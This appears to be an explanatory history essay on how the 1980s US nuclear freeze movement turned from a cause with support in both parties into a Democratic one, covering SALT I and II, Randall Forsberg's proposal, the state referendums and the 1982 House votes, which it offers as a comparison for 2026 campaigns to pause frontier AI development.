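# The 1980s nuclear freeze and the party politics of pausing AI

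## Arms control and the two parties before 1980

The nuclear freeze was a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. It won millions of American supporters in the early 1980s, at first in both parties, but within a few years it had become a Democratic cause. In 2026, campaigners against the race to build more capable AI adopted the word "freeze", and Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, recommended the nuclear freeze movement to them as a model. This raises the question of whether their cause will also become a one-party cause.

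Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An AI pause is a temporary or conditional halt to developing more capable ones, whether by law, treaty or agreement among companies. Party coding means that the public and politicians treat a position as belonging to one party. For example, Americans who hear that a candidate wants stricter gun laws will guess, usually correctly, that the candidate is a Democrat. In 1972, a senator's support for an arms treaty with Moscow was almost no help in guessing his party. By the end of 1980, it had become much easier to guess a senator's party this way, although most Americans had not yet heard of a nuclear freeze.

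### Warheads, launchers and deterrence

A warhead is the part of a nuclear weapon that explodes. A delivery vehicle is the missile or aircraft that carries it to the target, and both superpowers had three main kinds. Intercontinental ballistic missiles, or ICBMs, sat in silos on land. They were fast and accurate, but the enemy knew where they were. Missiles on submarines were the hardest to find. Bombers were slow, but a president could call them back. Oyos (1996) points out in *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* that the Americans divided their forces fairly evenly among the three, while the Soviets put most of theirs on land. Arguments about who was ahead were therefore hard to settle, because the answer depended on what one counted.

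Deterrence is the idea that a country will not attack if it expects unbearable damage in return. It requires that enough weapons survive a surprise attack to hit back, so the size of an arsenal matters less than how much of it the other side could destroy on the ground. Missiles in silos became more vulnerable when engineers learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a separate target, a technology known as MIRV. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, with one warhead apiece. An attacker must use at least one missile for every missile it destroys, and since some will miss, it will probably end up worse off than its victim. With ten warheads on each missile, the attacker can target all 1,000 silos with 100 missiles, so striking first starts to look like a way to win.

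Anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming warheads, also posed a difficulty. A country that could shield its cities might feel free to attack, and its rival would build more warheads to get through the shield. In the Congressional Record (1972), Edmund Muskie, a Democratic senator from Maine, supported limiting ABMs on the grounds that once both sides accept that they will remain open to retaliation, neither is likely to think seriously about starting a nuclear war.

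Any limit also needs verification, a way for each side to check that the other is keeping the agreement. The negotiators of the 1970s relied on "national technical means", which an EBSCO reference article explains as spy satellites and other technology for watching a country from outside. A satellite could photograph a silo but couldn't show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone, which largely explains why the negotiators limited launchers (silos and submarine tubes, and later bombers) before warheads.

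### Nixon's agreements

Arms negotiations with the Soviet Union passed from a Democratic administration to a Republican one with little dispute. Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat, announced in July 1968 that the two governments would negotiate, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, opened in November 1969 under his Republican successor, Richard Nixon, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) (SALT II)*. On May 26, 1972, Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defensive sites with 100 interceptors each, far too few to protect a whole nation. The Interim Agreement, often called SALT I, covered offensive missiles for five years.

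The SALT I Interim Agreement, signed by a Republican president, was in effect a temporary freeze on missile launchers, and it required little of either side. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States kept its 1,054 ICBM silos and the Soviet Union its 1,618. The United States could increase its submarine launch tubes to 710, and the Soviet Union to 950, if they retired older launchers. The agreement did not cover bombers or warheads, so both countries could still fit MIRVs to their existing missiles.

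Congress approved both agreements by wide margins. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, under the Democrat William Fulbright, backed them unanimously in July. Its members did argue over credit, and NZPA-Reuter's *Changes in Pact Text* reported that the committee struck out wording, proposed by Republicans, that praised Nixon. On August 3 the full Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2. Lang (2017), in *SMDC History*, names the two dissenters as James Buckley of New York, a Conservative who sat with the Republicans, and James Allen, a Democrat from Alabama. Both thought it immoral to give up a means of defending the population against nuclear attack.

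The partisan gap on a question is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who take a given position. The gap on the ABM Treaty was close to zero. Hubert Humphrey and Muskie, the Democratic ticket that Nixon had beaten in 1968, both spoke in favor of his agreements on the day of the vote. Muskie complained that the agreements did too little, since the Senate had just taken up a military procurement bill that kept the offensive buildup going.

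The most serious attack on SALT I came from a Democrat, Henry Jackson of Washington, who objected that the Interim Agreement left the Soviets with more missiles. The administration answered that the United States led in multiple warheads, bombers, overseas bases and overall technology. Jackson replied, "You cannot freeze technology", according to a news report reprinted in the Congressional Record. He meant that the American lead in quality would not last, while the agreement would preserve the Soviet lead in numbers. Jackson proposed an amendment calling for equal numbers in any future treaty, and the Senate passed it by 56 to 35 on September 14, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. The House had already approved the Interim Agreement by 330 to 7, and it accepted the amended text by 308 to 4.

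Republicans campaigned on this record. The party's 1972 platform listed "the nuclear arms race checked" among Nixon's achievements and promised to keep up the momentum of the talks. Two weeks before the party adopted it, Thomas Halsted of the Arms Control Association, a group that lobbies for arms control treaties, appeared before the platform committee. In his *Statement to the Republican Platform Committee* (1972), he offered Nixon and the negotiators the "warmest congratulations" and asked for much more arms control.

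The 1972 votes are somewhat weaker evidence of consensus than they look, because hardly anyone had to choose between party and conviction. Republicans were supporting their own president, and most Democrats were supporting a policy they already wanted. A later treaty signed by a Democratic president would be a harder test for Republicans, but they began arguing among themselves about arms control before such a treaty was signed.

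### Reagan against détente

Nixon pursued détente, a relaxation of tension with Moscow, and Gerald Ford continued it after Nixon resigned in 1974. Henry Kissinger was its main architect under both. Late that year Ford and Brezhnev met at Vladivostok and agreed on the outline of a second treaty, which would allow each side 2,400 launchers, of which no more than 1,320 could carry MIRVs. The outline adopted the principle of equal ceilings, which Jackson had demanded.

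In 1976 Ronald Reagan, a former governor of California, challenged Ford for the Republican nomination and attacked détente. On March 31 he bought half an hour of national television time. According to the *Text of Governor Ronald Reagan's Nationwide Television Address* (1976), Reagan told viewers that Washington was dropping the word "détente" but keeping the policy, that the United States had become "Number Two", and that peace would come only from restored military superiority. He said that Soviet strategic missiles were larger, more powerful and more numerous. Reagan was right about the number of missiles, but he did not mention the American lead in warheads and bombers, which Nixon's officials had relied on four years earlier. Ford's staff had a page-by-page list of the speech's alleged errors ready the next day.

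An elite cue is a signal from a trusted leader to supporters about what to think on an issue. A Republican who admired Reagan and had no firm view of détente could have formed one from that broadcast. In 1976, though, Republicans were getting opposite cues from Reagan and Gerald Ford, and Ford, who defended the arms talks, won the nomination. Arms control had become a dispute within the party, but it did not yet separate Republicans from Democrats.

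### The fight over SALT II

Jimmy Carter, the Democrat who beat Ford that November, wanted to go much further than Vladivostok. In March 1977 his secretary of state took two offers to Moscow, one for a cut of about ten percent and the other for cuts deep enough to leave each country with little more than a minimal deterrent. Carter had announced his ideas publicly before the Soviets saw them, and the Soviets rejected both offers. Oyos recounts that after two more years of bargaining, Carter and Brezhnev signed a treaty that looked much like the one Ford had left unfinished, with an added protocol on cruise missiles and other new weapons.

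SALT II would have lowered the ceiling to 2,250 launchers on each side, kept the limit of 1,320 launchers with MIRVs, and allowed each country one new type of ICBM. According to Time's 1979 article *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact*, the Pentagon had only about 2,240 launchers, so the United States would not have had to dismantle any. The Soviets would have had to scrap about 250, probably old ones.

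Opponents had organized well before the signing. Some of the best-informed belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, founded in 1976 to warn the public of a growing Soviet military threat. They included Paul Nitze, a former arms negotiator. The opponents' three main arguments, as Oyos sets them out, were that the treaty left the Soviets room to improve the quality of their missiles, that the United States could not reliably detect such improvements, and that a Soviet lead would have political effects even without a war. Daniel Graham, a retired general, predicted that Americans would be the ones deterred in a future crisis. These objections reflected a deeper disagreement about Soviet intentions. *SALT II*, a study from the conservative Heritage Foundation, traced the administration's case to an assumption that Moscow shared the American belief in the dangers of nuclear war and the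 need for limits.

Party labels predicted these positions only loosely. Oyos observes that most critics leaned to the right on foreign policy, "whether Republican or Democrat". A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, or 67 votes if all 100 senators take part. The Democratic whip, Alan Cranston, counted 50 senators for SALT II or leaning toward it, 30 against or leaning against, and 20 undecided, so Carter needed 17 of the 20 unless opponents changed their minds. Time's report of that count identified Jackson, who opposed the treaty, as the senator with the most influence over the outcome. John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat, favored the treaty in principle but doubted that Washington could verify it after losing the listening posts in Iran that had monitored Soviet missile tests. Joseph Biden, then a young Democratic senator, joked that half the public didn't know what SALT was.

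The Senate never voted on SALT II. Carter submitted the treaty in June 1979, the Soviet army invaded Afghanistan in December, and on January 3, 1980, he asked the majority leader to delay it, as the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records. Oyos judges that ratification was already too close to call by then. Both governments still observed the treaty's terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022).

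### Two candidates and two platforms

The two parties' leaders moved apart on arms control in the 1980 election. The Republican platform called the party's approach "markedly different from that of the Democratic Party", rejected SALT II as "fundamentally flawed" and demanded military superiority over the Soviet Union. It also called for vigorous work on missile defenses and condemned reliance on mutual destruction. Those positions conflicted with the reasoning behind the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which only one senator on the Republican side had voted against. The party broke with its past deliberately. An essay on the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly's website, *Republican Party Platform*, praised the word "superiority" as the line dividing believers in military strength from the school of accommodation, in which it included Kissinger. Muskie, by then Carter's secretary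 of state, told reporters that the Republican plan would bring an "ongoing arms race" (The Michigan Daily, *Muskie blasts GOP platform, says will lead to arms race*, 1980).

In 1980, the Arms Control Association published the candidates' answers to a questionnaire in *Arms Control and the 1980 Election*. Carter's campaign said that SALT II would force the Soviets to eliminate more than 250 systems. Reagan's campaign called the treaty "Strategic Arms Build-up" because the Soviets could add at least 3,000 warheads. Both claims could be true, since Carter was counting launchers and Reagan was counting warheads.

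Reagan was open to some arms control. He said he would discuss an agreement that legitimately reduced both arsenals if Soviet behavior changed. Such reductions cut existing weapons, whereas a freeze only stops additions. According to a later account in Time, he promised immediate preparations for a SALT III treaty in a television advertisement shortly before the election. The Republican platform also pledged to seek verifiable reductions, but it rejected "unilateral moratoria" on new missiles in Europe, which would bind only the Western side.

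So SALT II had become associated with one party, at least among leaders, but the wish for fewer nuclear weapons had not. Issue ownership, by contrast, is a lasting public belief that one party handles an issue better. For example, many voters believe Republicans are better at national defense, whoever their candidate is. A party can own defense in this sense even when most voters want a treaty it opposes.

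SALT had critics among supporters of disarmament as well as on the right. The Swedish diplomat Alva Myrdal had called the superpower talks a "game of disarmament" because they wrote an ongoing arms race into agreements instead of ending it. Evangelista (2026), in *Dr Strangelove Lives On*, finds the same complaint in the American peace movement that revived in Carter's last year, after NATO decided to station new missiles in Europe and news leaked of a presidential directive on fighting limited nuclear wars. These activists saw little value in a ceiling of 2,250 launchers, and in 1980 they began to ask for a freeze.

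## 1980 to 1982: a freeze proposal with support in both parties

Randall Forsberg, who wrote the proposal these activists took up, was a weapons researcher before she became a campaigner. In 1968 she took a typing job at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, where she later compiled its inventory of the superpowers' long-range nuclear weapons. In 1974 she came home to study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in a program that trained civilians for the Defense Department. Evangelista and Crawford, in their introduction to Forsberg's *Toward a Theory of Peace*, trace the freeze to what she learned from this work. New weapons were arriving faster than diplomats could negotiate about them, and the most dangerous were those that made a first strike look feasible. She thought SALT II addressed neither problem.

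### The Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race

In December 1979 Forsberg gave a ten-minute speech to about 600 peace activists at a conference. The main groups behind the conference already wanted the United States to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons, whatever Moscow did. She told them that if they made the demand bilateral, binding the Soviet Union too, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you," according to the historian Lawrence Wittner in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* (2010).

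Randall Forsberg explained her reasoning in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg, 1987*. Peace groups were asking for everything from the cancellation of one weapon to total disarmament, and the public was confused. Stopping one missile was too small a goal to mobilize people, disarmament sounded utopian, and unilateral restraint put people off. Lectures on the horrors of nuclear war made audiences despair unless the speaker also offered a first step. She told a reporter for Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral".

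One broad demand also made strategic sense. Stopping one missile would leave the Pentagon free to build another, and an agreement that limited one kind of weapon would push both countries toward the kinds it didn't cover, as happened when SALT I limited missile launchers but not warheads.

Forsberg's small research institute and three religious peace groups published her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980. It proposed a freeze on nuclear weapons, along with missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. According to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, both countries would stop making plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons, exploding test devices, assembling warheads, and testing or building missiles. The testing ban would block new designs, since neither military would rely on a weapon it had never tried. The production ban was meant to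 keep either side from stockpiling weapons that it could deploy quickly if the agreement collapsed.

Existing weapons would stay until the two sides negotiated reductions. Crews could repair them and replace worn-out ones with others of the same type, and a navy could replace an old submarine if the new one carried existing missiles. Some reactors would have to keep making tritium, a gas used in warheads, because half of it decays every 12 years. Fighter planes that could carry either nuclear or ordinary bombs were harder to deal with. Forsberg's supporters suggested allowing new planes only in a non-nuclear version, allowing them only as replacements, or leaving the planes out and freezing just their warheads.

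In her Scientific American article, *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze* (1982), Forsberg based much of her case for a complete halt on the claim that it would be easier to verify than a partial one. If a treaty allows some new missiles, an analyst who spots one has to work out whether it is legal. Under a freeze, any sign of a new missile would be suspicious. A ban covering every stage of production would also give more chances to catch a violation, because building a weapon in secret takes a factory, warheads, support equipment, trained crews and guards, and satellites or inspectors might notice any of these. The plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium were large, and American intelligence already watched the Soviet ones. International inspectors could check civilian reactors, as they did in other countries. With 20,000 to 30,000 warheads on each side, hiding a few dozen more would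 gain a cheat very little. The allowance for repairs and replacements weakened the argument somewhat, since some production lines would have to stay open.

### The first votes

Forsberg and a fellow activist, George Sommaripa, drew up a plan for 1980 to 1984. The campaign would win over peace groups, then large membership organizations, then "Middle America", and only then enter electoral politics. But volunteers in western Massachusetts put a freeze proposal on the ballot in three state senate districts in November 1980, which dismayed the movement's leaders, who thought it was too soon.

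The question was whether to instruct each district's state senator to vote for a resolution that asked the president to propose a freeze to Moscow and asked Congress to spend the savings on civilian needs. A state senator has no say over nuclear weapons, so voters risked nothing by saying yes. Across the three districts, 95,079 voted yes and 65,643 voted no, which is 59 percent in favor. Support varied widely. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *1980* returns show nearly 65 percent in favor in the Franklin and Hampshire district, which has several colleges. The freeze won 59 percent in the Berkshire district and passed by only 375 votes in the Hampden district, where a quarter of those who turned out left the question blank. Springfield, the region's largest city, voted no by 178 votes. Becket, Rowe and Wilbraham also voted no, so Wittner's count of 59 wins in 62 towns must be at least one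 too high.

Reagan won the presidency on the same day, and Forsberg later pointed out that some places had voted for both him and the freeze. Berkshire County, however, voted for Carter. Polidata's *Election History for Massachusetts* gives Carter 43 percent there, Reagan 40, and John Anderson, an independent, most of the rest. Carter and Anderson together received about 40,000 votes in the county, while the freeze received about 33,000 in a district of nearly the same size, so it could have passed without a single Reagan voter. The 1980 result is good evidence that a freeze could win an ordinary election, but weak evidence about whether Republicans liked it.

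The organizers tried to keep the movement from looking left-wing. Most people at the first national conference, held at Georgetown University in March 1981, were pacifists or longtime critics of military spending, and they chose as coordinator Randy Kehler, who had refused to serve in Vietnam. But they turned down offers of office space from East Coast peace groups and put the headquarters in St. Louis. The Call urged readers to take the proposal to town councils, school boards, garden groups and Kiwanis clubs before taking it to Washington. This approach worked well, but the national press hardly noticed. According to Forsberg, network news discovered the movement only in early 1982, when members of Congress took it up.

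In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze. Since the Republican Party's founding, Vermont had backed a Democrat for president only once, in 1964, so the result was harder to dismiss as the work of college towns. At a town meeting, unlike in a referendum, neighbors debate the question aloud before they vote.

### Ground Zero, Central Park and ten states

That April about a million people took part in Ground Zero Week, a series of films, debates and talks on the effects of nuclear war. Its organizer, Roger Molander, had worked on arms control at the White House under Nixon, Ford and Carter. His group, Ground Zero, took no position on the freeze, so schools and civic clubs could host its events without seeming to take sides. The events spread the fear of nuclear war that the freeze campaign needed to win support for its proposal.

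On June 12, 1982, as the United Nations held a special session on disarmament, nearly a million people marched and rallied in New York. Wittner calls it the largest political rally in the country up to then. Freeze campaigners also delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions at the UN. The rally's theme was "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs". The second half was a demand about the federal budget, made during a fight over Reagan's cuts to social programs. A Republican who supported both the freeze and the cuts would have felt out of place.

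The campaign's largest test came that fall, when about a third of the American electorate could vote on the question in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties. Wisconsin approved a freeze in September. In November it passed in California, Massachusetts, Michigan, Montana, New Jersey, North Dakota, Oregon and Rhode Island, and lost only in Arizona. The closest win was in California, with about 52 percent in favor. Reagan had gone there in July to warn that a freeze would leave the country open to nuclear blackmail, and his officials campaigned against the measure.

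Nine of the ten states, all but Rhode Island, had voted for Reagan in 1980. Montana and North Dakota, which both had missile silos, had done so by wide margins. Statewide results don't show how many of his supporters voted yes, but some county figures from Massachusetts come close. Barnstable County, which is Cape Cod, had preferred Reagan to Carter by 21 points. According to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *1982* returns, it voted for the freeze by 45,563 to 15,189, or 75 percent, compared with 69 percent in Berkshire County. Only about 40,800 people on the Cape had voted against Reagan in 1980. Even if all of them voted yes, almost 5,000 yes votes must have come from Reagan supporters or from people who had not voted in 1980. The most likely explanation is that many Reagan voters backed the freeze, though New England's Republicans were more liberal than most.

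The wording of the ballot measures differed by state. California's called for an immediate halt that both sides could verify. Michigan's would also have moved the savings to civilian use, and New Jersey's would have split them between "human needs and tax reduction", which gave conservatives a reason to support it. Massachusetts asked only that the government "work vigorously to negotiate" a moratorium and reductions, with appropriate verification, which few people in either party would object to.

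The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), published the day after the November vote, pointed to this weakness. It argued that a ballot offers only yes or no, and that many people had voted yes to express a general hope for fewer nuclear weapons. The same public had told pollsters for two decades that it would reject an agreement that left the United States behind or depended on Soviet honesty. The criticism was fair, because although the referendums established that the freeze was popular, they did not measure what voters would give up for it, or whether they would still want it if Reagan was right about the Soviet lead.

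### Who vouched for the freeze

On March 10, 1982, Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, introduced a freeze resolution in the Senate. Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Silvio Conte, a Republican, both from Massachusetts, introduced the same text in the House. The resolution was milder than the Call. Under it, the two governments were to "decide when and how to achieve" a mutual and verifiable freeze, giving special attention to destabilizing weapons, and then pursue major reductions. A senator could sign it without believing that a freeze was possible that year. Forsberg recalled that support grew within weeks from about 20 representatives and three senators to about 150 representatives and 20 senators.

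Hatfield made the coalition bipartisan, but he was an unusual Republican. As a young naval officer he had walked through the ruins of Hiroshima, and he had been one of the Senate's leading opponents of the Vietnam War. His support did not show that Republicans in general were likely to back the freeze.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Reagan Administration Confronts the Freeze and a Rising Popular Consciousness* (1982) gave Reagan's administration the "ironic credit" for the revolt, because of its loose talk about nuclear war, and credited Kennedy and Hatfield with giving the revolt a vehicle. Forsberg disagreed about the administration's role. She thought the failure of SALT II and the new generation of weapons would have produced a freeze movement even if Carter had won a second term. She also thought the politicians had got involved too soon. Evangelista and Crawford write that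 she feared the freeze would become captive to Washington before it had enough support in the country, and they think events proved her right.

Outside Congress, the most useful supporters were people who were hard to call naive about the Soviet Union. William Colby, who had run the CIA under Nixon and Ford, backed the freeze, which helped when opponents claimed that American intelligence could not detect cheating. Gene La Rocque, a retired rear admiral who led a research group critical of Pentagon spending, also backed it. Their endorsements made it harder to portray the debate as pacifists against people who understood weapons, though they did not strengthen the strategic case for a freeze, and many retired officers opposed it.

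Doctors brought medical authority to the campaign. Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose best-known speaker was the pediatrician Helen Caldicott, told audiences what a nuclear explosion would do to their own city and how too few doctors and hospital beds would be left to treat the burned. This implied that civil defense, which some of Reagan's officials favored, could not save people. Nursing, pediatric and public health associations endorsed the freeze, as did the U.S. Conference of Mayors and, as Wittner notes, many other groups that had never before taken a position on defense.

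Most large religious bodies also supported the freeze, apart from the fundamentalist denominations. The Catholic bishops mattered most politically, because Catholics were about a quarter of the population and roughly half of Catholic voters had chosen Reagan. The bishops had already declared in 1976 that it was wrong even to threaten an attack on civilians as part of a strategy of deterrence, and Cardinal John Krol repeated the point in Senate testimony on SALT II in 1979. But Cardinal Terence Cooke, who was responsible for Catholic chaplains in the armed forces, wrote in December 1981 that deterrence was morally tolerable as long as the country was sincerely looking for something better.

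A committee under Joseph Bernardin, the archbishop of Chicago, tried to settle the matter in a pastoral letter, a formal teaching document. It circulated two drafts in 1982. A third draft, in the spring of 1983, softened "halt" to "curb" in a call to halt new nuclear weapons, but the bishops voted to restore "halt". On May 3, 1983, they approved *The Challenge of Peace* by 238 votes to 9. The letter accepted deterrence only on strict conditions, and it supported immediate, bilateral and verifiable agreements to halt the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons. It thus endorsed the substance of the freeze without using the name. The bishops also opposed abortion and could not easily be described as an arm of the Democratic Party.

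### The strategic case against a freeze, and the replies

Henry Maar's *Freeze!* argues that the movement fundamentally changed the terms of the debate on nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's review of the book. Critics now had to explain to ordinary voters why both sides should not simply stop building nuclear weapons. Their most common answer was that the Soviet Union was ahead. According to the National Academies' account, their evidence was that the Soviets had deployed three new types of ICBM over ten years while the United States had deployed none, and that some 600 Soviet intermediate-range missiles faced no comparable American missiles in Europe. A freeze would cancel every American program meant to catch up.

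Supporters replied that the two arsenals were roughly equal overall. Like Nixon's officials in 1972, they set the American lead in warheads and bombers against the Soviet lead in missiles. They added that the United States was well ahead in cruise missiles, and that each country could destroy the other many times over. In The Texas Observer (1982), Forsberg called the administration's comparison "simplistic, misleading, and selective to the point of distortion". The supporters had the stronger case on the overall balance, but their only good answer on the missiles in Europe was that the wider balance protected the allies. The charge that a freeze locks in the rival's lead was also old. When the Johnson administration proposed a partial freeze in 1964, the Soviets turned it down because it would have left them behind.

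Some critics accepted that the arsenals were equal but objected, more persuasively, that equal forces can still be dangerous if they are vulnerable. Under a freeze, neither side could replace its exposed silo missiles with something harder to hit, such as a mobile missile with a single warhead. The freeze also would not stop Soviet work on air defenses and ways to hunt submarines, so American bombers, and perhaps one day submarines, would slowly become less safe.

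Forsberg's side answered that the weapons on order would make matters worse. The MX, a planned American missile with ten warheads, could destroy Soviet silos, and Moscow would respond in kind. A ban on missile tests would also discourage a first strike, a benefit that critics tended to overlook. A first strike needs thousands of warheads to work almost perfectly, while retaliation against cities needs only a few to get through. As years passed without a test, generals would lose confidence in their ability to strike first long before they doubted their ability to retaliate. Supporters added that no Soviet program then threatened American submarines. That was true in 1982, but a freeze was supposed to last, and the critics were right that it had no way of dealing with a breakthrough in submarine detection.

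Reagan's own argument was about bargaining. In remarks printed in The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*, he said it made no sense to freeze first and expect reductions later from a side that was "so far ahead". The Heritage Foundation reasoned that Moscow would not trade superior weapons for inferior ones, so Washington needed new missiles to offer in exchange. Forsberg thought this misdescribed her proposal, which treated a freeze as the first step toward reductions. She said Reagan wanted to trim the numbers while every new type of weapon went ahead. Their underlying disagreement was about what drove Soviet behavior. A freeze would make reductions easier if the Soviets built missiles mainly in response to American ones, but it would remove the incentive to reduce if they gave up missiles only under pressure. Neither side could settle this from the record up to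 1982, because the superpowers had never agreed to large reductions.

Verification was the weakest part of the proposal. The administration said that warheads are small and need no large factory, so even inspectors inside Soviet facilities could not be confident that no one was assembling them. It added that an open society like the United States would keep its word, while no one would know whether the Soviet Union had. Supporters' strongest reply was that small violations hardly mattered between such huge arsenals. But many experts who had defended SALT II, and so could not be accused of wanting impossible standards, also had doubts. They expected the negotiations to take years and the necessary inspections to be too intrusive for either government to accept. In SALT II, the two sides had argued at length over whether one Soviet bomber, the Backfire, counted as a long-range weapon. A freeze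 would raise the same question about every fighter plane that could carry a nuclear bomb.

Some of these experts opposed the freeze as a distraction from ratifying SALT II. Others endorsed it anyway because they saw it as the best way to push Reagan into serious negotiations. By the summer of 1982, people used "freeze" to mean Forsberg's complete halt, various partial halts, or a protest against the president's handling of arms control.

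## 1982 to 1984: how the freeze became a Democratic cause

When Congress first voted on the freeze, in June 1982, a good many Republicans supported it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a freeze resolution by 26 to 9 over Reagan's opposition, with seven Republicans in favor, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*. Those seven were at least 44 percent of the Republicans who voted, since no more than nine could have opposed it.

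### Two votes short

The committee's resolution called for a mutual and verifiable freeze, reductions, and approval of SALT II, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 590*. The SALT II provision was awkward for Republicans, whose platform had rejected the treaty two years earlier. A Republican who liked Forsberg's idea could support the resolution only by also endorsing Jimmy Carter's treaty.

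Reagan gave such members an alternative that also used the word "freeze". That spring he had backed a Senate resolution from Henry Jackson, the Democrat who had attacked SALT I, and John Warner, a Virginia Republican. According to Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*, their plan did not restrain new weapons until both countries had agreed to cut their arsenals to equal levels. Jackson worried most about the Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe. The plan had 61 sponsors in the Senate, about three times as many as the Kennedy-Hatfield freeze.

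William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, offered the House a similar text as a substitute for the committee's resolution. The Congressional Research Service (1982) summarized it as supporting a freeze after the two countries had sharply reduced their forces to equal levels. So the House was choosing between freezing first and reducing first. Neither version would bind the president.

The White House paid little attention until the last few days before the vote, then called or wrote to almost every wavering member, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite House vote, nuclear freeze may prove potent come November*. Reagan (1982) argued in a letter to the Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee that the freeze resolution would take away the Soviets' incentive to negotiate seriously. On August 5 the House adopted Broomfield's substitute by 204 to 202. One switched vote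 would have tied the count and defeated the substitute. Reagan wrote in his diary that his phone calls had worked (Reagan Foundation, 1982).

Roughly three-quarters of the Democrats who voted supported the original freeze, compared with about 15 percent of the Republicans. The partisan gap on the subject had grown from close to zero ten years before to around 60 points. It opened before Reagan's fiercest speeches against the freeze and before any Democrat had run for president on it. Still, dozens of Democrats voted with Reagan, including Samuel Stratton of New York, one of three members whom Reagan thanked in a statement for writing the substitute (Reagan Library, 1982). Conservative Democrats, known as boll weevils, had often joined the Republicans during Reagan's first two years, according to WGBH's *Congress under the New Reagan Administration*.

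After the substitute won, the House passed the amended resolution by 273 to 125. At least 69 of those 273 members had not voted for the substitute. Almost any member could therefore tell voters that they had voted for arms control.

### The freeze in the 1982 midterms

Freeze campaigners took the narrow defeat well. Their Washington representative, Reuben McCornack, told The Christian Science Monitor that the main aim had been to put members on record. The newspaper expected the clearest test that November in New York, where redistricting had set two sitting congressmen against each other. Local freeze groups supported Peter Peyser, a Democrat, against Benjamin Gilman, a Republican who had backed the president. Peyser had sent out a questionnaire, and 80 percent of the 12,000 replies favored an "immediate, mutual, and verifiable" freeze.

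Gilman won. He had protected himself in August by adding language to Broomfield's substitute that called the consequences of a continued arms race unacceptable and gave the highest priority to a successful arms treaty. In Illinois, Henry Hyde, a leading opponent of abortion, also won, defeating a challenger who argued that nobody who opposed a freeze could be truly "pro-life".

Supporting the freeze could also hurt a politician. A Texas congressman told The Christian Science Monitor that in his region only a vote to raise taxes would hurt a member of Congress more than a vote for an immediate freeze. Candidates in different regions thus had reasons to take opposite sides, and those reasons partly followed party lines.

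In the 1982 midterm elections, Democrats gained 26 House seats, and voters approved freeze measures in eight of the nine states that voted on them that day. But unemployment was above 10 percent, and a president's party usually loses seats in a midterm, so the gains are weak evidence that the freeze helped Democrats win. The gains more clearly improved the freeze's chances in the next House vote, because most Democrats supported a freeze and most Republicans opposed it.

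### Charges of Soviet manipulation

Reagan's officials saw the movement as a threat to both their weapons program and their party. Robert McFarlane, then deputy national security adviser, later described it as "a serious partisan political threat that could affect the election in '84".

In October 1982 Reagan told veterans' groups that people who wanted to weaken America had inspired the freeze movement and were manipulating "honest people who want peace". At a press conference in November he said foreign agents had helped start it and keep it going. White House aides pointed reporters to magazine articles, including one in Reader's Digest by John Barron, who wrote about the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service.

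Two inquiries examined the charge. The House Intelligence Committee took testimony from the CIA and the FBI and published it in December 1982. Its chairman, Edward Boland, a Massachusetts Democrat, said the hearings offered no evidence that the Soviets directed, managed or manipulated the freeze movement. The FBI's conclusion carried more weight because Boland's party mostly supported the freeze. In a report released in March 1983, the bureau described Soviet efforts to influence American peace groups, partly through organizations sympathetic to Moscow, but it did not believe the Soviets had a dominant role in the movement or controlled it.

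Reagan was right that Moscow liked the freeze and tried to promote it, but wrong about who started and ran it. Forsberg had written the proposal, and local volunteers had first put it on the ballot. Soviet support was also poor evidence against a bilateral agreement, because such an agreement needs the support of both sides.

The charge was still a strong elite cue. Few people could closely follow the strategic case against a freeze, which involved warhead counts and the survival of missile silos, but anyone could understand that the Russians wanted a freeze. The College Republicans printed posters of Soviet troops in Red Square with a caption urging support for a U.S. nuclear freeze. In a June 1982 fundraising letter, Jerry Falwell, the Baptist preacher who led the conservative Christian lobby Moral Majority, promised to campaign against the "freeze-niks". The next spring he bought full-page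 advertisements in more than 70 newspapers and attacked the freeze in sermons carried by some 400 television stations.

### The "evil empire" speech

On March 8, 1983, as the House prepared to take up the freeze again, Reagan spoke to the National Association of Evangelicals in Orlando, Florida. The speech is famous for the phrase "evil empire", which Reagan used in a passage about the freeze. He asked his listeners to beware of the temptation of pride when they discussed freeze proposals. By this he meant declaring themselves above the conflict, holding both sides equally at fault, and ignoring "the aggressive impulses of an evil empire".

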